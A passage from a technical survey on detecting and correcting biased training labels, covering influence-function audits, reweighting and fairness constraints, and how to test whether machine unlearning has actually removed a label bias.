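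The auditor also has to choose what to measure on the trusted set. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, compared three measures on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% random label errors and 5,000 trusted examples. The measures were the loss, the network's raw score for the correct class, and the margin between that score and the highest competing one. The table gives the share of wrong labels among the 10% of examples that each combination ranked as most harmful. Picking examples at random gives about 20%.

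| Method | Loss | Raw score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |

The loss, which is the usual choice, was never the best by this measure. Deleting the 10% of training examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the raw score, but by only 1.1 when it used the loss. The label errors in these tests were random, and the best choice may differ for systematic errors.

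### Tests on patterned errors

Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of turning influence, computed with TracIn, into a single suspicion score. One was self-influence, and the other three use a validation set with correct labels. *Marginal influence* adds up an example's influence on the whole validation set. *Average absolute influence* averages the sizes of those influences, ignoring their signs. *GD-class* adds up the influences separately for each class and keeps the lowest total.

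The researchers used samples from three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and three tabular datasets (Jannis, Forest Cover and Epsilon). They trained the tabular models from scratch, but started with image models that had already been trained on photographs, in one case CIFAR-10 itself. In one condition they flipped 10% of all labels at random, and in another they relabelled some examples of one class as one particular other class. They used each signal to flag as many examples as there were errors, and scored the result with F1.

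Self-influence performed best on the random errors, though less well when they were rarer. Its F1 fell substantially when only one class was mislabelled, especially for models trained from scratch. It may have fallen because the errors supported one another, or because mislabelling one class produces fewer errors in total, since self-influence also performed worse when random errors were rare. The comparison does not separate these two causes.

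Marginal influence did worst, which the researchers attribute to cancellation. A wrong "negative" label can harm trusted positives while helping trusted negatives, which leaves its total influence near zero. The ranking order may also have contributed. The researchers say they ranked every signal from highest to lowest, but a high TracIn total marks a helpful example.

Using absolute influence avoids cancellation but discards the sign, which matters for finding biased labels. With one trusted positive from group B, the average absolute influence is proportional to 0.24 for the wrong labels and 0.36 for the right ones, so ranking by it would also flag the right ones first.

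Another way to limit cancellation is to average influence only over trusted examples that the model misclassifies. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, used this to look for biased labels. They took the handwritten fours and nines from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. At one threshold, influence flagged almost 90% of the roughly 1,190 wrong labels and 0.4% of the correct ones, about 40 images.

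The result was much weaker on chest X-rays, where the researchers relabelled 20% of the images showing fluid around the lungs as showing none. Wrong labels still tended to score higher, but many correct ones also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels, compared with all ten for a misclassified digit. The researchers suggest that the network had not fully learned to classify the X-rays, and that using the Hessian of its last layer alone was too crude. In both tests, 80% of the affected class still had correct labels, so neither covered the case where wrong labels outnumber correct ones.

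### How accurate the estimates are in deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. That holds for suitably regularised logistic regression, but deep networks have many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula's estimates by removing training examples one at a time, training further and comparing the actual changes in loss with the estimated ones. They report the agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated.

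For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network of 2,600 weights and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. It also varied with the test image and with weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. On ImageNet it was below 0.15 for both images tested. This was partly a problem with the comparison itself, because two more passes over the complete ImageNet data changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, enough to hide the effect of removing a single photograph. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring groups of examples instead, which suits biased labels because the harm comes from their combined effect.

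In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three accounted for most of it: retraining from new random weights instead of the trained ones, adding a stabilising term that keeps the weights close to their trained values, and computing the estimates before training had finished. The errors from the linear approximation and from solving it inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Influence functions therefore don't closely predict the result of retraining, but they estimate quite well how the existing model would change if it were adjusted to drop an example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same, which is arguably more useful to an auditor repairing a finished model.

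Newer methods follow the training process. *MAGIC* (2025) computes the exact influence function by differentiating through every training step, and it predicts the effects of changing the data almost perfectly when the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed. The training procedure must be smooth enough to differentiate, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. Methods that need less compute also improve when they match the real training procedure. TracIn assumes simple gradient descent, but many networks are trained with the AdamW optimiser. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with true influence by 10% to more than 300% in four settings. More precise estimates do not make up for a biased trusted set. In the 1,000-label example, the estimates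 are almost exact, but a wrong trusted label still reverses them.

Errors are also harder to trace in language models because many different training examples can support the same behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, trained a second model without them, and kept the test sentences that only the first model got right. They then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. For their largest model, the best method reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where a plain word search scored 100%. Many of the top-ranked sentences without the pattern were related evidence, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". An auditor who deleted every highly ranked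 example would therefore lose much sound data.

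## Correcting a bias that shows only in the totals

In the 1,000-label example, the annotators labelled 50% of group A positive but only 20% of group B. An auditor can see this gap without knowing which labels are wrong. Researchers in fair machine learning use such gaps in two ways. They give some labels more weight, or they require the classifier to treat the groups equally in some measurable respect. Both methods need an assumption about how the groups would compare if every label were correct.

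### What the labels cannot reveal

The 100 inputs in group B with 40 positive and 60 negative labels are all truly positive, but an auditor couldn't tell that from the labels. They would look the same if the annotators had made no mistakes and only 40% of such inputs were positive. The best answer for all 100 is "positive" in the first case and "negative" in the second, and more labels from the same annotators wouldn't show which case is true.

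If the annotators never label a true negative as positive, the number of true positives among these inputs could be anything from 40 to 100, and the best answer changes at 50. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) found more generally that several different biases could have produced the same dataset, so nobody can choose the right correction without prior information.

Knowing the true totals is rarely enough either. In *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) considered the case where errors depend only on the true class and the auditor knows each class's true share of the data but not the error rates. They proved that this information is enough to identify the best classifier only when there are two classes of equal size. Group B meets these conditions, so an auditor who knew that half of it was truly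 positive could find its best classifier, but the auditor couldn't confirm that share from the recorded labels.

The most direct way to find out whether the 60 negative labels are mistakes is to check a few of them against trusted labels. Influence functions could then trace others like them. Collecting several labels per example can also help if the annotators make their mistakes independently. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) analyses this approach.

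Other methods assume something about the classes or the errors. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) assumes that most labels are correct and that neither class's distribution of inputs is a mixture containing the other's. The second assumption rules out the explanation that the annotators made no mistakes, because group B's true negatives would then include many inputs of the same kind as its true positives. *MIND* (2026) covers error rates that vary from input to input, and assumes that each input's rates are a combination of a few shared patterns.

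An auditor can use a test from Favier and colleagues to check whether an assumption is possible, though not whether it is true. Here, the labels are compatible with a true share of positives between 20% and 50% in group B, but only 50% in group A, so the two groups could have equal rates. If 60% of group A had been positive, equal rates would be impossible, at least under a bias that depends only on group and true class.

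### Reweighting the labels

If the auditor assumes that both groups have the same true share of positives, they can give each of group B's 40 positive labels a weight of 4. This produces 160 positives against 160 negatives, or 50%, as in group A. All the extra weight falls on the 100 affected inputs, where 60 labels are wrong and 40 are correct. The correct labels now outweigh the wrong ones by 160 to 60, so the ideal learner classifies every input correctly, even though the auditor never identified a wrong label.

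Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a general theory of this correction. They imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but has a bias. Their model treats the biased labels as the closest possible to the true ones that still contain a certain amount of unfairness. In symbols, the biased label function y_bias is the function ŷ that minimises

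average of KL(ŷ(x) ‖ y_true(x)), subject to average of ⟨ŷ(x), c_k(x)⟩ = ε_k for every k.

- y_true(x) gives the true label probabilities for input x.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
- c_k expresses a fairness rule. *Demographic parity*, for example, requires the same rate of positive answers in every group.
- ε_k is the amount by which the biased labels break rule k. The true labels are assumed to break none of them.

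This problem has a known solution, which the researchers turn around to express the true labels in terms of the biased ones:

y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) · exp(Σ λ_k c_k(x, y)).

The sign ∝ means the probabilities for each input still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Each λ_k is unknown and measures the strength of one bias. With demographic parity and one disadvantaged group, the formula multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group.

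The exponential factor can also be used to weight the training examples. Jiang and Nachum proved that training on the weighted, biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels with a different mix of inputs. At each input x, the weight of a label times its biased frequency equals φ(x) · y_true(y | x), where φ(x) is the same for every label. The weighted labels are therefore in their true proportions, and φ(x) changes only how much the input counts. A flexible model can still learn the right answer for each input if it has enough data, but it could need an enormous amount. With ten features, halving the error bound in their theory takes about 17 million times as much data, unless the data have a simpler underlying structure.

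The 1,000-label example fits this theory only loosely. Multiplying the odds by a finite number can't turn a certain positive into a 40% chance, so the theory doesn't cover annotators who mislabel inputs whose class is certain. With a weight of 4, the predicted probability for group B's positives rises from 0.4 to 160/220, or 0.73. It should be 1, but 0.73 is still high enough to classify them correctly.

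### Finding the weights

The strength of the bias is unknown, so Jiang and Nachum find it by trial and error:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights and every λ set to zero.
2. Measure the gap between each protected group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.
3. Raise λ for a group whose rate is too low, or lower it for one whose rate is too high, by the gap times a step size.
4. Give positive labels in that group e^λ times the weight of negative ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.

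In the 1,000-label example, suppose group B is the protected group, the step size is 1, and the classifier gives yes-or-no answers. The first classifier predicts "positive" for none of group B and 40% of all inputs, so λ becomes 0.4 and the weight 1.49. Any weight above 1.5 would work, but 1.49 is just too low, since the 40 positive labels now count for 59.7 against 60 for the negative labels. The next round raises λ to 0.8 and the weight to 2.23, which gives 89 against 60. The classifier then predicts "positive" for half of each group, and the loop makes no further changes.

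### How well reweighting works in tests

Jiang and Nachum ran 100 rounds of this loop on five standard datasets. These are their results for demographic parity, with error measured against the recorded labels:

| Dataset and task | Error, ordinary training | Error, reweighted | Fairness gap, ordinary training | Fairness gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing: who buys a product | 9.41% | 9.63% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
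| COMPAS: who reoffends | 31.49% | 35.44% | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| Communities and Crime: which areas have high crime | 11.62% | 30.06% | 0.421 | 0.011 |
| German credit: who is a good risk | 24.85% | 25.15% | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| Adult: who earns over $50,000 | 14.15% | 16.51% | 0.117 | 0.004 |

On all five, reweighting left a smaller gap than either adjusting the finished model's decision thresholds or penalizing unfairness during training. When the goal was equal true-positive rates, reweighting left the smallest gap on only three.

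The error rates are harder to interpret because they are measured against the recorded labels. On Communities and Crime, error rose from under 12% to 30%. That is a serious loss of accuracy if the labels are right, but if they are biased, part of the rise may be a correction, since even a perfect classifier can score worse than a biased one against biased labels.

A further experiment avoided this problem by using known true labels. The researchers relabelled a random 20% of the handwritten digits in MNIST as twos, then reweighted the training examples until the classifier predicted "two" 10% of the time. Accuracy on correctly labelled test digits was 88.18% with ordinary training, 96.16% with reweighting and 97.85% with true training labels. Adjusting the finished model's outputs gave 89.79%, and the training penalty gave 94.05%. This is good evidence that reweighting can recover most of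 the lost accuracy, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers supplied the correct target of 10% and most labels for every digit were still right.

Few datasets have both naturally biased labels and a second, better set. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one in *ABCFair*, covering 856 school students. They trained models on people's predictions of how the students would do, then scored the models against both those predictions and the actual results. They tested a range of fairness methods, though not Jiang and Nachum's. Fairer models were less accurate against the predictions but more accurate against the actual results. Methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the actual results, so tests that use only biased labels may favour the wrong method. The dataset is small, and the actual results may contain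 some bias too.

### Requiring equal true-positive rates

A developer can also keep the weights unchanged and restrict which classifiers the training procedure may choose. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied when such a restriction recovers the best classifier. In their model of labelling bias, annotators label group A correctly but label each true positive in group B as negative with probability ν. The best classifier marks the same share of each group positive and is equally accurate on both.

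*Equal opportunity* requires the classifier to find the same share of positives in each group (the true-positive rate). The developer can measure this rate only on the recorded labels, but the bias doesn't distort it. Group B's positives are mislabelled at random, so those still labelled positive are a representative sample of the group's actual positives.

| Classifier | Recorded positives found in A | Recorded positives found in B | Disagreements with recorded labels | True errors |
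|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased: all of B negative | 400 of 400 | 0 of 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct | 400 of 400 | 40 of 40 | 60 | 0 |
| All of B positive, A correct | 400 of 400 | 40 of 40 | 160 | 100 |
| Everything negative | 0 of 400 | 0 of 40 | 440 | 500 |

Without a constraint, training selects the biased classifier because it matches the most labels. An equal-opportunity constraint excludes that classifier because its true-positive rate is 1 in group A and 0 in group B. The correct classifier satisfies the constraint, with a rate of 1 in both groups, and it matches the most labels of the classifiers that remain.

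Blum and Stangl proved that this works under labelling bias whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0,

where r is group B's share of the population and η is the chance that an input's true label differs from the best classifier's answer. In the example r = 0.2, ν = 0.6 and η = 0, so the left side is 0.76. When η is zero, the condition means that the annotators must have mislabelled fewer than half of all the true positives in the two groups combined. The constraint links the groups, so a classifier can reject group B's positives only by rejecting group A's as well. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones by 440 to 60, where within group B alone they were outnumbered by 60 to 40.

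*Equalized odds*, a stricter rule that also requires equal false-positive rates, fails here because it excludes the correct classifier. That classifier classifies 60 of group B's 160 recorded negatives as positive, an apparent false-positive rate of 37.5%, while its rate in group A is zero. To satisfy the rule while still finding every positive, a classifier would have to wrongly classify 150 of group A's 400 negatives as positive. Its true accuracy would be 85%, below the biased classifier's 90%. *GFLC* (2025) cites experiments in which fairness constraints applied to wrong labels likewise reduced accuracy for groups whose labels were correct.

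Blum and Stangl also considered demographic parity an inadequate constraint. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later derived exact conditions under which it does recover the best classifier. Demographic parity would work in the 1,000-label example, where the correct classifier marks half of each group positive. Sharma and Deshpande also extended the equal-opportunity result to cases where some inputs are harder to classify than others.

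Equal opportunity can succeed where reweighting fails, because a second bias can hide the first in the totals. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is truly positive. Suppose group B has 400 members, 100 of them positive. If two-thirds of its negatives never enter the dataset and annotators mislabel half of its positives, 50 of the remaining 200 members are labeled positive. That is still a quarter, so reweighting to match group A changes nothing, even though half of group B's positives are mislabeled. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier if group A is large enough and the labels are not too noisy.

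### When the groups really differ

If the annotators in the 1,000-label example were right and only 40 of the 100 inputs are positive, a weight of 4 makes the learner answer "positive" for all 100 and get 60 wrong, compared with 40 under ordinary training. Equal opportunity fails in the same way. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates even though their arrest rates differ greatly.

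Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the damage in simulations with accurate labels. They used an older form of reweighting, which multiplies each example's weight by

(share of the group × share of the class) / share of examples in both.

Reweighting pulls every group towards the overall positive rate, so it lowers predictions for groups whose rate is higher. In one set of simulations, a condition affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of everyone else. Reweighting added six percentage points to the share of minority cases the model missed, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap in missed cases between the groups shrank, but about three-quarters of that improvement came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal the extra missed cases.

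Whether reweighting helps depends on why the recorded rates of a condition, such as postpartum depression, differ between groups. If clinics screen women from minority groups less often, the records undercount their cases, and reweighting may partly correct this. If the condition really is more common among these women and the records are accurate, reweighting makes the model miss more of their cases.

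A way to detect the bias without assuming equal rates would therefore be useful. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) breaks down confident learning's table of likely errors by group to check whether the errors tend to go in one direction. This could help when the model hasn't fully learned the bias. In the 1,000-label example, the table contains no errors, so breaking it down by group would not reveal the bias.

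A developer can also leave the group with suspect labels out of training. Blum and Stangl point out that if one classifier is best for both groups, a developer can learn it from group A alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that training on group A alone could be fairer than training on both groups, even when the label bias was fairly weak. This method assumes that the same features mean the same thing in both groups, instead of assuming equal rates.

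### Applying the correction to a finished model

Reweighting and training constraints both require retraining the model instead of editing it. Jiang and Nachum's loop retrains it up to 100 times, which takes little compute for the simple models they used on the five datasets but could take too much for a large network.

Changing the decision threshold takes much less work. Favier and colleagues note that correcting the probabilities within each group amounts to choosing a different threshold for that group. A weight of 4 on group B's positive labels has the same effect as lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. Group B's positives, which score 0.4, then pass, while its negatives, which score zero, do not. However, the developer has to know the group of every new input, and the bias remains in the model's weights.

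A corrected classifier can also help build a forget set for machine unlearning. In the 1,000-label example, it disagrees with the recorded labels on exactly the 60 wrong ones, because each input's true class can be determined from its features. From the totals alone, an auditor could say only that each of group B's 160 negative labels has a 37.5% chance of being wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) notes that the actual pattern of mistakes generally stays unknown, and that even estimating these chances requires each group's true positive rate.

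## How to tell whether a bias has been removed

Developers usually test a repaired model on held-out data, but this can mislead them if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. In the 1,000-label example, the biased classifier would score 96% and a fully repaired one 94%, so a developer who relied on the score would undo the repair.

### Test labels that share the bias

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They flagged suspicious labels with confident learning, then had five crowdworkers check each one, or only a sample of them for the two largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. About 6% were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. Most of the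 errors were systematic.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images whose labels needed correcting. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn patterns of label error more closely. The choice of images may also have contributed, because it favours models similar to ResNet-50, a relative of ResNet-18. ResNet-50 supplied the suggested corrections, and an image was included only if most of the crowdworkers agreed with the suggestion. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

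Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, largely avoided this selection problem by relabelling all 50,000 images with a team of seven trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The table compares their results for EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own training labels, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, on images with only one valid label.

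| Images | EVA-02 correct | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original label agrees with the new one (28,685) | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| Original label disagrees with the new one (2,763) | 35.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 loses its large lead on the images with wrong labels, as we would expect if it had learned ImageNet's errors from the training data. However, the annotators could see other AI models' suggestions while they worked, which may have biased the new labels towards GPT-5.4's answers.

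Collecting a new test set in the same way doesn't solve the problem. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images gathered by closely following ImageNet's original procedure, and Volkov's team estimates that at least 436 of its labels are wrong. Test sets built from images that current models get wrong can be worse. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 of its classifiers got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all the images. In the 1,000-label example, the same selection would pick out only correct labels, because the biased classifier's only apparent failures are the 40 correctly labelled positives in group B. A disagreement between a classifier and a label doesn't show which one is wrong, so somebody has to check the labels.

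Agreement with the training labels is even less informative, because a network can eventually memorise them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with 8% to 58% wrong labels. After 40 passes over the data, the networks' predictions differed from at most 1.9% of their training labels. The researchers' audit uses the pattern of each example's gradient across the weights but not its size, which shrinks as the network fits the label. It flags a label when the pattern fits another class better. On the same networks, its estimates of the error rate were 54% to 96% of the true values. On CIFAR-100 photographs labelled by people, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between similar ones.

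### Corrected accuracy and accuracy on unaffected inputs

A better test uses trusted labels and scores the affected inputs separately. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define two measures for this:

- corrected accuracy = P(the model gives the true label | the input is of an affected kind)
- accuracy on unaffected inputs = P(the model gives the true label | the input is of any other kind)

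In the 1,000-label example, the affected inputs are group B's 100 positives and the unaffected inputs are the other 900.

| Classifier | Accuracy on recorded labels | True accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Accuracy on unaffected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 96% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Overcorrected: all of B positive | 84% | 90% | 100% | 89% |
| Fully repaired | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

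The biased and overcorrected classifiers have the same true accuracy, but one still has the original bias and the other has replaced it with the opposite bias. Only the two separate measures distinguish them. (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller use "corrected accuracy" for accuracy on a whole test set after correction, which would be 90% for both.)

These measures need enough trusted labels of the right kind. If a classifier correctly classifies all 50 checked positives from group B, its true error rate on such inputs could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A random test sample would need about 500 inputs to include 50 such positives. The developer also has to know which kinds of input the bias affects, and Goel's team acknowledges that this isn't always possible.

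They also measure corrected accuracy at different discovery rates. A method can then be scored by the lowest discovery rate at which it reaches, say, 90% of the corrected accuracy of a model retrained without any bad examples. For retraining in the 1,000-label example, that rate is 35%, because an auditor has to find 21 of the 60 wrong labels before the 40 right ones outnumber the remaining wrong ones.

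### The interclass confusion test

Nobody usually knows every wrong label in a real dataset, so it is hard to judge an unlearning method on one. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, therefore planted the errors themselves. Their interclass confusion test has four steps:

1. Choose two classes, such as cats and dogs, and pick the same number of training examples from each.
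2. Swap the labels of the chosen examples, so that the cats become "dog" and the dogs become "cat", and train a model on the whole dataset.
3. Give the unlearning method the swapped examples as its forget set.
4. Count how often the unlearned model still mistakes one class for the other.

The researchers take the last count twice. On the swapped training examples, it measures *memorisation*, or how much the model retains of particular wrong labels. On unseen cats and dogs, it measures *generalisation*, or how far the confusion extends to new inputs. A model that has memorised individual mistakes without learning a general rule from them can do badly on the first and well on the second. Generalisation matters more for a biased model because it determines how the model treats new inputs.

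Both counts use *targeted error*, which ignores unrelated mistakes:

targeted error = (A inputs classified as B + B inputs classified as A) / (all A and B inputs tested)

A cat classified as a frog counts towards ordinary error but not targeted error, so a model that guesses at random among ten classes has an ordinary error of 90% but a targeted error of 10%. An unlearned model isn't expected to reach zero targeted error, because cats and dogs look alike and some of the remaining labels may be wrong. The researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the swapped examples.

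In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they swapped the labels of half the training cats and half the training dogs, 2,000 of 4,000 in each class. Under the majority rule, the model should then have no basis for telling cats from dogs. It confused 927 of 2,000 unseen cats and dogs (46%), which is close to chance.

The test is still used, for example in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), and Goel's 2024 paper uses it alongside a poisoning attack. Goel's team says passing it is necessary but not sufficient. The label errors it introduces affect both classes equally and fall on randomly chosen members of each, while natural errors often run mostly in one direction and depend on the input.

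### Learning as well as forgetting

The test also shows that removing mislabelled data can require a model to learn something new. The original model can't tell cats from dogs, so erasing what it learned from the swapped examples doesn't give it that ability. A model retrained on the 4,000 correctly labelled cats and dogs in the retain set learns the difference. Goel and colleagues therefore expect methods that never use the retain set to do badly on this test.

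In the 1,000-label example, too, erasing the effect of the 60 wrong labels could leave the model undecided about group B's positives unless it also learned from the 40 right ones. Correcting the model is easier with only two classes, because pushing it away from a wrong "negative" label necessarily pushes it towards "positive", whereas with ten classes, pushing it away from "dog" doesn't teach it that the animal is a cat.

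### Retraining or fine-tuning the last layers

Goel's team proposed two simple methods that do learn from the retain set. Both keep the early layers of the network fixed and change only the last k. EU-k ("exact unlearning") resets those layers to random weights and retrains them. CF-k ("catastrophic forgetting") continues training them from their existing weights without the forget set, because networks tend to forget data they are no longer trained on. CF-k removed about as much confusion as EU-k in half as many passes over the data.

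These are the results for CF-k on a 110-layer network, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Swapped training images still confused (of 4,000) | Unseen cats and dogs confused (of 2,000) | Error on the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 (75%) | 927 (46%) | 6.9% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 1,226 (31%) | 335 (17%) | 6.5% |
| Last 50 layers fine-tuned | 569 (14%) | 229 (11%) | 6.1% |
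| Retrained from scratch | 390 (10%) | 184 (9%) | 6.4% |

On unseen images, fine-tuning 50 layers removed 94% of the confusion above the retrained model's level, and fine-tuning ten removed 80%. Neither made the model worse at recognising the other classes. Fine-tuning ten layers was much less effective on CIFAR-100, where the researchers had swapped labels between maples and oaks on 400 training images. The fine-tuned model still confused 325 of those images, compared with 395 for the original model and 64 for the retrained one. Fine-tuning 50 layers reduced the number to 86.

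Confusion between similar classes was harder to remove than confusion between dissimilar ones, such as frogs and horses. Natural label errors often involve similar categories, so they may be harder to remove too. Confusion was easier to remove if the original training had discouraged memorisation by stopping early and using CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another. Changing ten layers of such a model worked nearly as well as changing 50 layers of an ordinary one.

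Changing only the last layer left most of the information from the swapped examples in the network. The last layer can only recombine the features that earlier layers produce, and the wrong labels had helped to shape those features. A more common test, in which the model must forget a whole class, did not reveal this problem because retraining the last layer alone was enough to match a fully retrained model.

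*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. After one unlearning method, a network never correctly identified images from a CIFAR-10 class it was meant to forget. But when the researchers trained a new final layer on the network's features, it recognised 92.5% of them, close to the original model's 94%. A model retrained without that class reached 77% on the same check, because features learned from other classes also help, so only the gap between 77% and 92.5% suggests incomplete forgetting. The experiments removed classes rather than biased labels, but they show that a model's outputs can look normal while its features still reflect the removed data. A developer who plans to keep training a repaired model should therefore measure its corrected accuracy again after that training.

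### Why resembling a retrained model is not enough

Many studies judge an unlearned model by how closely its weights or outputs match those of a retrained one. Santana and Cordeiro, for example, define the goal of unlearning wrong labels as approximating the retrained model's distribution of outputs. Goel's 2022 paper proves that two common versions of this comparison can miss a bias completely. Two networks can have arbitrarily similar weights and test error, yet differ almost as much as possible in fairness (similar accuracy for different groups) and in robustness to small changes in the input.

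The proof constructs such a pair. Each input has several ordinary features that indicate the right answer and one extra feature, which is zero for all but a small minority of inputs. The later layers of both networks enormously amplify the extra feature's contribution. The first network gives the feature a weight of zero, so it has no effect, and the network classifies every input correctly. The second gives it a tiny weight, which is enough for the feature to override all the others, and the network misclassifies the entire minority. If the minority makes up 1% of inputs, the networks' test errors differ by one percentage point, but the accuracy gap between the minority and the other inputs is zero in the first network and 100 points in the second. A small change to the extra feature can also reverse the second network's answer for any input.

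The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, and real networks may rarely behave this way. But milder cases appeared in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, the model with 50 fine-tuned layers had about the same overall test error as the retrained one (9.25% against 9.33%) but confused 229 unseen cats and dogs, compared with 184 for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the original model's overall error was less than two percentage points above the retrained model's, but it confused more than twice as many unseen maples and oaks.

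The retrained model can also be a bad standard, because it learns from any wrong labels that nobody has found. In the 1,000-label example, when only 15 of the 60 wrong labels have been found, an unlearning method could match the retrained model perfectly and still have a corrected accuracy of zero.

### Why membership inference does not detect bias

The usual privacy check for unlearning is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on. If the attack can't distinguish the forget set from unseen examples, researchers often conclude that the model has forgotten those examples.

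This check tests for memorisation, so a model can pass it and remain fully biased. In the 1,000-label example, the ideal learner gives every positive in group B a probability of 0.4 for "positive", whether or not the input was in the training data. An attack based on those probabilities can only guess which inputs were used in training, yet the model misclassifies all of these positives. Conversely, a repaired model could classify every input correctly and still reveal which examples it trained on. That would matter for private data, but Goel and colleagues point out that correcting bad data doesn't require privacy.

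The check also has weaknesses as a test of forgetting. *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed attack doesn't prove that a model has forgotten an example. The attack has learned only to separate training data from unseen data, and unlearning can give the example features unlike those of unseen data. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that testing randomly chosen examples underestimates how much private information an unlearned model reveals.

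### Choosing settings when the true labels are unknown

Unlearning methods have settings, such as the number of layers to change and the number of passes over the data. Developers normally choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on a validation set, but if the validation labels have the same bias, a biased model would score higher. Even with accurate labels, removing the bias may barely change overall accuracy if the affected inputs are rare.

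For cases where nobody knows the correct labels of the forget set, Goel's 2024 paper proposes a different score:

score = ½ × validation accuracy + ½ × share of forget-set examples whose predicted class changes

A method does better on the second half if it changes the model's answers on the bad examples. In the 1,000-label example, suppose the forget set contains all 60 wrong labels and the validation data have the same proportions as the training data.

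| Model after unlearning | Forget-set predictions changed | Score with biased validation labels | Score with true validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 48% | 45% |
| Changed only on the 60 examples | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Fully repaired | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The score makes it easy to rule out a model that hasn't changed. But if the validation labels are biased, a model that has memorised new answers for the 60 examples and still misclassifies similar inputs scores slightly better than one whose bias has been removed. Accurate validation labels correct this ranking.

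They don't fix every problem with the score. If the annotators had mislabelled only 30 of group B's 100 positives, the ideal learner would already classify all 100 correctly, and a method would score higher for getting the 30 forget-set predictions wrong. With more than two classes, any change in a prediction counts as a success, even if an image of a cat goes from being classified as a dog to being classified as a frog.

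A small number of trusted labels would avoid these problems. Whoever identified the forget set may already know the right labels for some of it, and can check a few dozen more inputs of the same kind that the model hasn't trained on. The developer can then choose the settings with the highest corrected accuracy on those inputs, provided that accuracy on unaffected inputs doesn't fall. The final test needs a separate group of trusted examples, because the best score among many settings will be partly due to luck.

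## Removing wrong labels once they have been identified

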